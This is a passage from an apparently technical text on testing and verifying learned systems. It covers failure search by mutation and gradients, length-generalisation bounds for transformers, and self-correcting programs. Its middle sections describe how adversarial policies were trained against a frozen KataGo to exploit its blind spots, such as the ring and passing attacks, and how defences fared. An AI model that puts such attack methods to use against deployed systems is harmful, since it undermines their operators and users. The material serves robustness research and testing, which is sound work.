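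*Mutation* starts from an input the method gets right and makes one small change at a time, keeping those that seem to bring a failure closer. Suppose the tester starts with two 20-digit numbers whose last digits produce a carry, and scores each new pair by how far that carry travels. Replacing a random digit with a random value extends the carry about once in 200 tries, because the tester has to pick one of the two digits in the next column, out of 40 digits in total, and then the one value in ten that makes that column add up to 9. Extending the carry through nine more columns therefore takes at most about 1,800 tries on average, whereas finding a carry that long by drawing random pairs takes about 200 million.

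This is so fast only because the tester already suspected carries. *Coverage-directed* search doesn't require the tester to suspect a particular weakness. In ordinary software, it keeps any mutated input that makes the program run a line of code that no earlier input reached. A network performs much the same operations on every input, so the tester instead keeps inputs that push some internal unit to a new level. This requires access to the activations, and the network may still answer correctly when an activation is unfamiliar. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs neither gradients nor training to search for situations where a game-playing program fails. It uses quality-diversity search, a family of methods that keep the best example found in each of many categories, so one easy failure doesn't crowd out the rest.

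A tester who has the weights can use *gradient-guided change*. The gradient of the loss shows which small changes to the input would increase the error fastest. Digits can't change by small amounts, but the network represents each one as a list of numbers, so the tester can estimate the effect of replacing digit $a$ with digit $b$ at one position:

$$\Delta\ell\approx(v_b-v_a)\cdot\nabla_{v_a}\ell$$

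Here $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the two lists. One gradient calculation ranks all 360 or so single-digit replacements, and the tester tries only the most promising ones. If the network is fully confident on eight-column carries but fails on nine, the gradient will be close to zero and the ranking nearly useless.

The tester can also *train a second model to find failures*. This requires running the network many times, but not necessarily access to its weights. The second model proposes sums and is rewarded whenever the network gets one wrong. Its first proposals are roughly random, so it might need 200 million sums to get its first reward. Starting with an early saved copy of the network is easier. If that copy already loses carries that pass through two further columns, it will fail on about 8% of random pairs. As the second model improves, it can move on to later copies.

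### The opponents that beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It also looks ahead before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) estimated that KataGo with 4,096 visits was already much stronger than the best human players.

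They trained an *adversary* by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, so the attackers had to be able to run that network on any position but didn't need its weights. Training began with older versions of KataGo that did no search and moved on to stronger ones whenever the adversary won often enough. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

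The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. Human players would normally have agreed that some of the adversary's stones were dead and removed them, so a Go player could call these wins a technicality. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, and they trained a new one.

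The second adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 97.3% of games against the original with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

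Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. An experienced Go player, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, argues that these programs misjudge the same final positions, and that the adversary did poorly because it had memorised sequences of moves that only KataGo would follow.

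Results with a human player support this. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, although a human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. Other people have since used the same strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and three more programs. For comparison, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two stones from KataGo and beat it 2–1 in July 2026. In the deciding game, he mostly avoided fights and relied on solid territory.

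### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions where an opponent was setting up the ring. The adversary's win rate fell until it lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the defended program with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own defence, which by then had been running for much longer. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

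| Defended program | How the new adversary wins | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, fresh adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, fresh adversary | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, last round's adversary | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
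| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The ring attacks mostly differed from the original in details that matter little to a human defender, such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it.

The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. The fresh adversary's win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits also shows real progress. After nine rounds of training, the program lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier adversaries, but a fresh adversary trained with less than 5% as much compute as the program still beat it at 512 visits.

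Later work hasn't settled whether a better architecture would be enough. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the old adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. They started every game from one of 24 recorded openings that already contained a ring, and they didn't train a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that a program can be nearly immune to an old adversary and still lose to a retrained one, so the 24% probably understates the program's vulnerability.

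KataGo released transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but that concerns ordinary games. In August, the former champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat top Go programs by deliberately playing nonsense, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said this in a livestream, and it doesn't establish that the newest networks have this weakness.

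### What self-play leaves out

KataGo learned from *self-play*, games against itself. If $P_{f,g}$ is the distribution of positions that arise when program $f$ plays opponent $g$, self-play trains $f$ on $P_{f,f}$. An opponent that plays differently changes the distribution, and the adversary's training searches for the $g$ whose change hurts $f$ most. Self-play doesn't protect $f$ against such an opponent, even though each side tries to exploit the other's mistakes, because both sides have the same blind spots and so miss the same mistakes.

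KataGo's developer David Wu explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that rings are rare in self-play, and what the program learns about other large groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. Rings also come in an enormous number of variations, and an adversary that finds one winning variation gains little by looking for more. Wu's best guess about the gift attack is that the network learned to ignore the exact form of the repetition rule because it is irrelevant in more than 99.9% of positions.

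Tseng and colleagues call self-play a likely cause, because the vision transformer's losses rule out convolutional networks as the explanation. The experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that the rarity of rings in the training data may matter more than who played the games. Their networks learned from a million games between strong human players, who also rarely build rings, and the purely convolutional one still lost 70% of the games that began with a ring. Some of these losses may just reflect poor play, because the networks are weaker than KataGo.

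Self-play can also leave weaknesses that a tester can find without training an adversary. In Nim, for example, players take objects from heaps, and a simple formula gives the perfect move, so the tester can check the method's moves against it. *Impartial Games* (2022) found that self-play methods like KataGo's have increasing difficulty with Nim as the board grows. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) notes that games that always begin from the opening position may provide too little training on important later positions.

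### Reporting a search that finds nothing

After a million random tests without a failure, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it doesn't apply to a million inputs chosen by a search, because they aren't a random sample. The tester can report only that a particular search found no failures. The report should therefore state which search methods the tester used, what access each had, how many runs and how much computing power they took, where they started and when they stopped. For example, "mutation and a trained second model, without access to the weights, found no errors in 100 million sums of up to 20 digits" is much more informative than "we found no errors".

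The amount of computing power used in the search matters because the next weakness may take far more to find. Training the ring adversary took 109 times as much computing power as training the passing one. The type of attack matters too, since Wang and colleagues also tried several hand-written attacks on the patched KataGo and none worked well. A tester who had only those attacks would have called it robust.

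For programs that play games, the quantity behind all this is *exploitability*, the amount by which the best possible opponent beats what it could achieve against perfect play:

$$\text{expl}(f)=\max_g u(g,f)-v$$

Here $u(g,f)$ is opponent $g$'s average result against $f$, and $v$ is the best average result an opponent can get against a perfect player. In small games, a computer can find the best opponent exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does with linear programming. In Go, this is infeasible, and any trained opponent gives only a lower bound.

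*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates exploitability by freezing a program and training an opponent until it stops improving, but an opponent can stop improving because it is stuck. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the programs they had trained on, which made those programs look robust. The adversary from round nine beat all three programs. A tester should therefore repeat the training from several starting points before concluding from an opponent's low win rate that a program is robust.

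### Planting failures to measure the search

To check whether a search would have found a failure, a tester can run it on copies of the method with planted faults. Suppose a colleague makes 30 faulty copies of the adding network, mixes them with sound ones and gives them all to the tester without revealing the faults. The tester searches each copy using the same techniques and budget as for the real network.

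| Planted fault | Copies | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Loses carries that pass through nine or more further columns | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong when the two numbers are equal | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong on one randomly chosen pair of numbers | 10 | 0 |

The overall score of 17 out of 30 means little because it depends on how many faults of each kind the colleague planted, but the results for each kind are useful. The search found all ten carry faults, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 74% of faults like these. The last row shows that some failures are practically impossible to find by trial and error, because testing pairs near the faulty one gives no hint of it.

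How the colleague plants the faults affects the result. A small program that changes the network's answers on chosen inputs is precise, but a gradient search can't find the fault because it isn't in the weights. Retraining the network puts the fault in the weights, but may also damage its answers to similar sums and make the fault easier to find than a natural one. Old versions of a network with known natural failures avoid these problems. For example, a tester could check whether a new search method finds the ring weakness in the 2022 version of KataGo.

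It's tempting to go further and estimate how many real failures remain. If the search finds $k$ of $m$ planted failures along with $u$ real ones, a standard estimate of the total number of real failures is

$$\hat U=\frac{u\,m}{k}$$

A tester can estimate how many failures a search has missed by planting known failures and counting how many of them the search finds. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The estimate assumes that planted and real failures are equally easy to find, but testers can only plant kinds of failure they have thought of. A search could find every planted case in which the Go program KataGo passes when it shouldn't, and still miss its mistakes with ring-shaped groups of stones. The estimate is also zero whenever the search finds no real failures, however poor the search was. Ruling out kinds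 of failure that nobody planted takes a certificate or a test of every case.

### The dispute over fairness

Many people find these tests unfair. The ring adversary's play is bizarre, amateurs can beat it, and it trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. A score against such an opponent therefore seems irrelevant to ordinary games.

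Some searches do deserve this criticism, because an input that can't arise in the target domain doesn't refute a claim about that domain. Wang and colleagues themselves object to another group's attack because it added two moves to the board, and the resulting position implied that KataGo had just chosen a bad move it might never have played. But the ring arises through legal moves, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

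The most important reply is that people choose their inputs. Once the ring strategy was public, any opponent could learn it, so KataGo's failure rate could rise without any change to KataGo. A rate measured on games from before the discovery, though accurate at the time, would then have been misleading. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws the conclusion in its title. That seems too strong for ordinary games, where these programs play better than any human, but it is right if "superhuman" means that no human can reliably beat them.

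A method can also receive strange inputs when nobody is trying to break it. Suppose an accounting program uses the adding network to subtract 20-digit numbers. It calculates $a-b$ by adding $10^{20}-b$ to $a$ and removing the leading 1, a common technique in computing. When two accounts balance, $a$ equals $b$ and the sum is exactly $10^{20}$. Unless the number ends in several zeros, this sum requires a carry through nearly every column, so a network that loses long carries would get it wrong. Similarly, programs that choose the best of many options by a learned score tend to pick options whose scores are mistakenly high.

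The objection is right for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. Rings hardly ever appear in those games and nobody gains from causing a mistake, so the failure rate on such games is the relevant figure. The same goes for a hospital scanner if patients can't choose what their scans look like. The replies are right for prize matches, fraud detection, and an adding network that other programs will call in ways its developer can't foresee. Even there, perfection may be the wrong standard. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so a powerful enough search will always find a mistake. Tseng and colleagues instead ask whether a program avoids game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make, and how much computing power it takes to train an opponent that beats it. This weaker standard isn't enough for a developer who claims that a network adds every pair of numbers correctly, because that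 claim includes the strange pairs.

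## When finitely many tests can settle every input

When a search finds no mistakes, a better search might still find one. For some claims, though, finitely many tests can settle every input. If the domain is small enough, the tester can test every input. Otherwise, the tester needs to know something more, such as a fact about the task that relates the answer on one input to the answers on others, or a fact about the method that implies it can't be right on all short inputs and wrong on a long one.

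### Trying every input

Suppose the adding network runs on a thousand processors, each doing a million sums a second.

| Numbers of up to | Ordered pairs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 digits | $10^{10}$ | 10 seconds |
| 8 digits | $10^{16}$ | 4 months |
| 9 digits | $10^{18}$ | 32 years |
| 10 digits | $10^{20}$ | 3,200 years |
| 20 digits | $10^{40}$ | $3\times10^{23}$ years |

With about 30 times as much hardware, the tester could finish nine digits in a year, which is roughly the practical limit. Testing 20 digits would take 300 billion years even with a trillion times the original hardware. Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs of each small transformer would have covered every pair of numbers below 65,536. Exhaustive testing is even harder for text, because a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{20}$ possible four-token prompts.

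A complete check also covers only the system that the tester ran. Warmbrand (2003) points out in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that a program that passes on every input may still fail on faulty hardware. Even on sound hardware, a network can change its answer, because a processor that adds the same numbers in a different order may round differently and change a close decision between two digits.

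### Correcting a method that is mostly right

In 1993, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a way to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is almost certainly right on any given input. It works for multiplication modulo $N$, where only the remainder after division by $N$ counts. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the corrector picks $x_1$ and $y_1$ at random from 0 to $N-1$ and sets $x_2=x-x_1$ and $y_2=y-y_1$, both modulo $N$. It then asks the program for four products and adds them:

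$$xy\equiv x_1y_1+x_1y_2+x_2y_1+x_2y_2\pmod N$$

For example, to find 20 × 30 modulo 97, the corrector might write 20 as 63 + 54 and 30 as 85 + 42, both modulo 97. The four products of these parts are 20, 27, 31 and 37 modulo 97. They add up to 115, which equals 18 modulo 97, as does 20 × 30 = 600.

Whatever $x$ is, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each equally likely to be any number below $N$, and the same goes for the parts of $y$. Each of the four questions is therefore a uniformly random pair, although the four depend on one another. If the program is wrong on 1% of all pairs, the chance that at least one of the four answers is wrong is at most 4%. The corrector repeats the whole procedure 11 times with new random splits and returns the answer that comes up most often. This can be wrong only if at least six of the 11 trials are wrong, which has a probability of at most

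$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,0.04^{\,j}\,0.96^{\,11-j}\approx1.6\times10^{-6}$$

With 21 trials, the limit falls to about one in ten billion.

Unlike in ordinary sampling, the randomness comes from the corrector's choices rather than from the input. Even if someone deliberately asks for a product the program gets wrong, the corrector's chance of returning a wrong answer is less than two in a million. If the program makes no mistakes on 300 random products, the $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. So if $N$ has 20 digits, 300 tests can support a claim about all $10^{40}$ or so pairs.

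However, the claim is about a new method that calls the program 44 times for each answer. The program alone still gives the same wrong answers as before. The calculation also requires the program to treat each question separately. A chatbot that sees its earlier answers in the same conversation might repeat a mistake, and then the 11 trials would no longer be independent.

The tester doesn't even need a reference program. Warmbrand describes a *self-test* that checks two relations on random inputs, where $P(x,y)$ is the program's output:

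$$P(x_1,y)+P(x_2,y)\equiv P(x_1+x_2,\,y),\qquad P(z,y)+y\equiv P(z+1,\,y)$$

A program that always outputs 0 satisfies the first relation but almost never the second. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that nearly always satisfies both must be right on most inputs, which metamorphic relations usually can't show. With about 5,000 checks of the first relation and 140 of the second, the self-test rejects, at 95% confidence, any program that is wrong on at least one pair in 16. The test is stricter than the corrector needs. A program that is wrong on 1% of pairs would probably fail, because each check of the first relation involves three products and the test allows violations in fewer than 1% of checks. A program that passes may still be wrong on up to a sixteenth of pairs, so the corrector needs 166 trials to bring the chance of a wrong answer below one in a million.

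None of this helps the adding network, because the corrector would have to add up the pieces, and a program that can do that could add the original numbers directly. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore require the corrector to do something easier than the task. The method is useful for multiplication because adding is easier than multiplying.

### Which tasks have this structure

The general requirement is a *random self-reduction*, a way to calculate the answer for any input from the answers for inputs that are each uniformly random. Warmbrand's list includes multiplying whole numbers, calculating powers modulo $N$, and multiplying matrices and polynomials over a *finite field* (a finite number system in which division works, such as arithmetic modulo a prime).

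Every polynomial over a large enough finite field has such a reduction. To evaluate a polynomial of degree $d$ at $x$, the corrector picks a random $r$ and calls the program at $x+r, x+2r, \ldots, x+(d+1)r$. Along this line, the polynomial depends on one variable and still has degree at most $d$, so its values at these $d+1$ points determine its value at $x$. For a polynomial of degree 100, the corrector makes 101 calls per trial, and the simple calculation above guarantees that most trials are right only if the program is wrong on less than about 0.5% of inputs.

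Until recently, mathematicians had to find these reductions by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, built a program that looks for them by running a function on related random inputs and fitting equations to the results. It found reductions for 43 of 80 functions, and for 64 when a language model could suggest new kinds of query. One was the first known reduction for the sigmoid function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is common in neural networks. If $a$ is the function's value at $x+r$ and $b$ its value at $r$, the reduction simplifies to

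$$\sigma(x)=\frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+b(1-a)}$$

The 80 functions came from the literature on self-testing and functional equations, so 80% success is weak evidence about functions in general. Real numbers also cause two problems that arithmetic modulo $N$ avoids: there is no uniform distribution over all of them, and if the program works only in a limited range, $x+r$ may fall outside it.

Most tasks for learned methods lack any such structure. Nobody can split a photograph of a cat into random images whose labels determine the original label. A uniformly random image looks like noise and has no right label. Sorting has part of the structure, because shuffling a list doesn't change the sorted result. A tester can therefore correct a network that fails on certain orders by shuffling the list several times and taking the most common output. But shuffling leaves the numbers unchanged, so it wouldn't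 help Gatmiry and colleagues' one-layer networks with a run of consecutive numbers.

There is evidence that *NP-complete* problems, which include many planning and scheduling tasks, have no random self-reduction. Their solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) recounts a proof by Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow that if any of these problems had such a reduction, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite ladder of problem classes, would collapse to its third level. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely. The proof covers reductions that choose all their questions in advance. Whether the result also holds when later questions may depend on earlier answers was still open in 2013.

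### Agreement on short inputs

If the structure of the task doesn't make finitely many tests enough, the structure of the method may. Suppose a tester knows that a machine adds two numbers column by column from the right, and that its only memory of earlier columns is which of ten internal states it is in. A correct adder needs two states, for carry and no carry. When both add the same two numbers, they can be in at most 20 combinations of states.

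In the shortest sum the machine gets wrong, the same combination can't come up before two different columns. If it did, we could cut out the columns between them and get a shorter sum with the same mistake. The shortest failure therefore has at most 20 columns, so a machine of this kind that is right on every sum of up to 20 columns is right on sums of any length.

*Length complexity* generalises this number. Take a class of rules, each with a size $|g|$, such as the length of the shortest program for it. The length complexity at size $c$ is the greatest length at which two different rules of size at most $c$ can first disagree:

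$$\Lambda(c)=\max_{\substack{g\neq h\\ |g|,\,|h|\le c}}\ \min\{|w| : g(w)\neq h(w)\}$$

If both the method and the right answers follow rules of size at most $c$, agreement on all inputs up to length $\Lambda(c)$ implies agreement everywhere. This is consistent with the earlier argument that finite data never determine a rule, because the size limit excludes most of the alternatives. But the limit can't easily exclude every wrong rule that matches the right one on short inputs, since some of these rules are simple. For example, the rule that adds only the last 15 digits is quite simple, and any class that contains both this rule and real addition has a length complexity of at least 16 digits.

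Knowing the length may not make the test practical, either. The ten-state machine has a limit of 20 columns, which means $10^{40}$ pairs again. (A tester who can inspect its states needs at most 2,000 checks, one for each combination of states and pair of digits.)

### Transformers with limited precision

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) derives such a limit for transformers with any number of layers. These transformers have *fixed precision*, meaning that they round every number they calculate to a member of a finite set $F$. They also have no position encodings, so token order affects their output only because each token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones.

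Attention in such a network adds up contributions from earlier tokens. Under the paper's rules for rounding and overflow, extra copies of a token make no difference beyond a fixed number. So the network can retain only a finite list of facts about the past, such as "at least three a's have occurred" or "a b has occurred after an a". Once such a fact becomes true, it stays true however much more text the network reads.

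Henry and colleagues combine the trained network with a *teacher*, a transformer of the same kind that gives the right answers, into one machine that reads a string and reports whether the two have disagreed yet. Because its facts change in only one direction, this machine never returns to a state it has left. In the shortest string that leads to a disagreement, every symbol must change the state, since otherwise we could delete that symbol and get a shorter string with the same result. The string can't be longer than the greatest possible number of state changes, which is at most

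$$C=\min\left\{r\Big(L_sD_s|F|^{\frac{D_s}{H_s}+1}+L_tD_t|F|^{\frac{D_t}{H_t}+1}\Big)+1,\ \ \binom{rL_s+|\Sigma|}{|\Sigma|}\right\}$$

Here $L$, $D$ and $H$ are the number of layers, the width and the number of attention heads, $s$ denotes the trained network (the student), and $t$ denotes the teacher. $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different symbols, and $r$ is a constant that depends on the rounding. If the two networks agree on every string of up to $C$ symbols, they agree on all strings.

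Even for a toy network with two layers, 12 symbols and $r=100$, the second expression is about $10^{19}$. A better proof could lower this limit, but not to a small number in every case. Henry and colleagues construct a number system with about $4k$ values and two small networks that use it. One outputs 1 from position 2 to position $k+1$, then outputs 0 because its attention overflows. The other outputs 1 at every position from 2 on. The two networks therefore give the same outputs on every string shorter than $k+2$ symbols. With 65,536 values, the most that 16 bits allow, $k+2$ is about 16,000.

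The lemma also can't certify the adding network, because no teacher exists. A transformer of this kind has only finitely many possible states after reading two numbers, so it can produce only finitely many answers, but there are infinitely many sums.

#### Small average errors stay small

A second version of the result allows some mistakes. Suppose we draw strings uniformly from all those with at most $K$ symbols, and the network disagrees with the teacher on a share of at most $\varepsilon$. If

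$$K\ge|\Sigma|\left(C+\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon+\sqrt{\ln^2\tfrac1\varepsilon+2C\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon}\right)$$

then the share stays below $3\varepsilon$ when the maximum length is any number above $K$. With two symbols, $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, strings of up to 51 symbols are enough to keep the error below 3% at a million symbols.

As long as the combined machine can still change state, each random symbol has at least a one in $|\Sigma|$ chance of changing it. After $K$ symbols, it has therefore settled permanently in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. More than half of all strings of up to $K$ symbols have length $K$, so the error at that length is at most $2\varepsilon$. Any new disagreement on a longer string comes from the unsettled cases, which add at most $\varepsilon$.

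Of the four claims, this supports a family claim with one distribution for each length, but not the arbitrary-input claim, because a network can satisfy the family claim and still fail on every string that fits some rare pattern. Only the first version, which requires no disagreement up to length $C$, covers arbitrary inputs.

#### Longer examples or more of them

Henry and colleagues also show how the length of the training strings trades off against their number. With $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols, the error at any greater length is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by

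$$N\cdot\Pr\big[\text{Bin}(K,1/|\Sigma|)\ge C\big]$$

where Bin is the number of successes in $K$ independent attempts. The probability in this formula is a lower limit on the chance that a random string is long enough for the two networks' combined behaviour to settle. The constant grows with the size of the networks. The table gives the probability for two symbols and $C=10$, with the number of strings and the total amount of text needed for the same guarantee. Both are relative to the number of strings needed at length 40.

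| Training length $K$ | Probability | Strings needed | Strings × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 89% | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 1 | 40 |

There is no guarantee for strings shorter than length 10, however many the developer uses. Just above that length, a small increase greatly reduces the number of strings needed, but increases beyond about 25 don't reduce it further. These figures come from an upper bound on the error, so actual training might need fewer or shorter strings. But Henry and colleagues also construct tasks for which the error must depend on the same product.

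They proved the formula for idealised learners, one of which draws random weights until a network fits all the training data. To see whether ordinary training behaves similarly, they trained standard 32-bit transformers on three kinds of task. In the first, the network reports whether a string of a's and b's has switched letters a given number of times. In the second, it reports whether every letter of an alphabet has occurred. In the third, it reports which letters have so far followed the current one. A test string counted as correct only if the network was correct at every position.

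Tasks that needed a larger teacher generally also needed more and longer training strings. With a fixed amount of text, fewer but longer strings usually gave the best accuracy on strings five times as long. The formula was less accurate about the effect of the trained network's size. Width had little visible effect, and more attention heads greatly helped on the alphabet task.

These results support the general shape of the trade-off but don't test the value of $C$. Henry and colleagues kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, so some points may be based on only one of the ten seeds. In the first two tasks, the right answer also stops changing once the condition is met, which usually happens early in a long random string. Strings in which the last letter of the alphabet first appears after thousands of other letters would be a harder test.

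### Counting programs and Hilbert's tenth problem

Real transformers seem to do more than this class allows. For instance, they can learn to tell whether a string has more a's than b's, which requires counting without a fixed limit. Researchers describe this ability with C-RASP, a small programming language for reading strings. A C-RASP program can look at the current symbol, count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare sums and differences of such counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a program can check that brackets match and never nest more than four deep by verifying that the opening brackets so far exceed the closing ones by 0 to 4 at every position, and by 0 at the end. Attention can do this kind of counting by giving every position so far equal weight.

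Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* that, under an idealised model of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a version of C-RASP with position information can express. They report that transformers tend to fail on other tasks. One task outside this class is *flip-flop*, in which the network must find the last symbol that wasn't a filler. Carrying in addition has the same form. The carry depends on the last column that didn't add up to 9, however far back that is, so columns that add up to 9 are the filler. This suggests why long carries would be a weak point for a network that has to work them out in one step. A model that writes down each carry as it goes only has to read the previous one.

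For C-RASP, Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate an upper limit on length complexity, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. These transformers round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists.

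Yang and colleagues turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution. They first break the equation into steps of the form $x=c$, $x+y=z$ and $x\cdot y=z$, and represent each variable by how often its letter occurs. Constants and sums are then simple comparisons of counts. Multiplication is harder because C-RASP can't multiply two counts. For $2\times3=6$, the string is

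$$xx\ \ zzyZZY\ \ zzyZZY\ \ zzyZZY$$

with two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters serve only for checking. At every y, the program requires the z's so far to exceed the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y it requires them to be equal. This forces each block to contain as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the product. The program joins the strings for all the steps with separators, and checks that each variable has the same count in every part.

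If the equation has no solution, this program is the same rule as one that rejects every string. If it has one, the shortest string on which the two programs disagree spells out a solution. If an algorithm could calculate an upper limit on length complexity, we could settle any such equation by checking every string up to that length. Matiyasevich's result shows that no algorithm can settle them all, so length complexity must outgrow every function that a computer can calculate.

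Even for a simple equation, the first input on which two networks disagree can be too long to test. The smallest solution of $x^2-61y^2=1$ in positive whole numbers has $x=1{,}766{,}319{,}049$, and a string that encodes it contains $x^2$ copies of one letter, more than $3\times10^{18}$. A network that followed the program for this equation would give the same answers as one that always answers no in every test that anyone could run.

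*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) had found computable limits for programs with one layer and for some with two. The results don't contradict each other because the two-layer programs in that paper, unlike the bracket example, can't compare a difference of counts with a constant.

Yang and colleagues also studied transformers that round inside attention, the kind Henry and colleagues studied. These correspond to C-RASP programs that can count only up to a fixed threshold. They have a limit too, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case no smaller limit works, because a short program can contain a large number. For example, the condition "at least $2^{40}$ a's" takes about 40 binary digits to write, but no string of fewer than a trillion symbols satisfies it, so tests on those strings can't distinguish it from a condition that is never true.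 The two papers measure size differently, so their limits aren't directly comparable.

### What this means for deployed models

A deployed language model accepts only a limited amount of text, so its domain is finite and the result about uncomputable lengths doesn't apply to it. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million tokens has $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ inputs of maximum length. That is too many to enumerate, and the lemma for fixed precision doesn't make a complete test feasible either.

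The positive results are hard to apply to deployed models, most of which have position encodings, which Henry and colleagues leave out. Their closest substitute is attention limited to a window of recent tokens, which makes the required length grow much faster. Their lemma also applies only if the class contains a teacher, and nobody has shown that it does for most tasks people care about, such as answering legal questions. The negative result carries over better, because it holds for every class of methods that includes the two-layer transformers in the proof.

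This rules out a guarantee of success, but ordinary training may still succeed. Yang and colleagues assume that the learner sees every string up to some length and fits them all perfectly. They reason that a task that is hard under these conditions must be harder for ordinary training. That is right if the aim is certainty, but their proof concerns the worst pair of rules in the class, and ordinary training may rarely produce a rule that works up to a trillion symbols and then fails. Papazov and colleagues' networks mostly learned rules that worked far beyond the training length, even though the training data didn't exclude rules that stopped working sooner.

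Yang and colleagues also suggest that the need for extremely long strings may be one reason why transformers' accuracy eventually falls as inputs get longer. That is possible, but a poor choice among simple rules seems a more likely cause. The tasks in such experiments are usually simple, and networks often fail at lengths only a few times those in training, while the hard pairs in the proof need far longer strings.

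A perfect score on inputs up to some length never proves by itself that a method works on longer ones. The developer also has to show that the method belongs to a class with a known limit on how long the test inputs need to be, and that the test reached that limit. The worst case over the whole class may be far worse than that of a particular network, whose weights the developer can examine directly.

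## Proving or predicting behaviour from the model's internals

A trained network's weights determine its answer to every input, tested or not, but it is hard to work out what they imply without running the network on every input.

### Bounding a network by hand

Many networks use an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Two such units make a tiny network:

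$$f(x)=\text{relu}(x)+\text{relu}(-x)$$

Suppose we want to prove that its output is at most 1 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. *Interval bounds* track the range of each quantity in turn. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so does $-x$. Each ReLU output then lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, although the first does so only at $x=1$ and the second only at $x=-1$.

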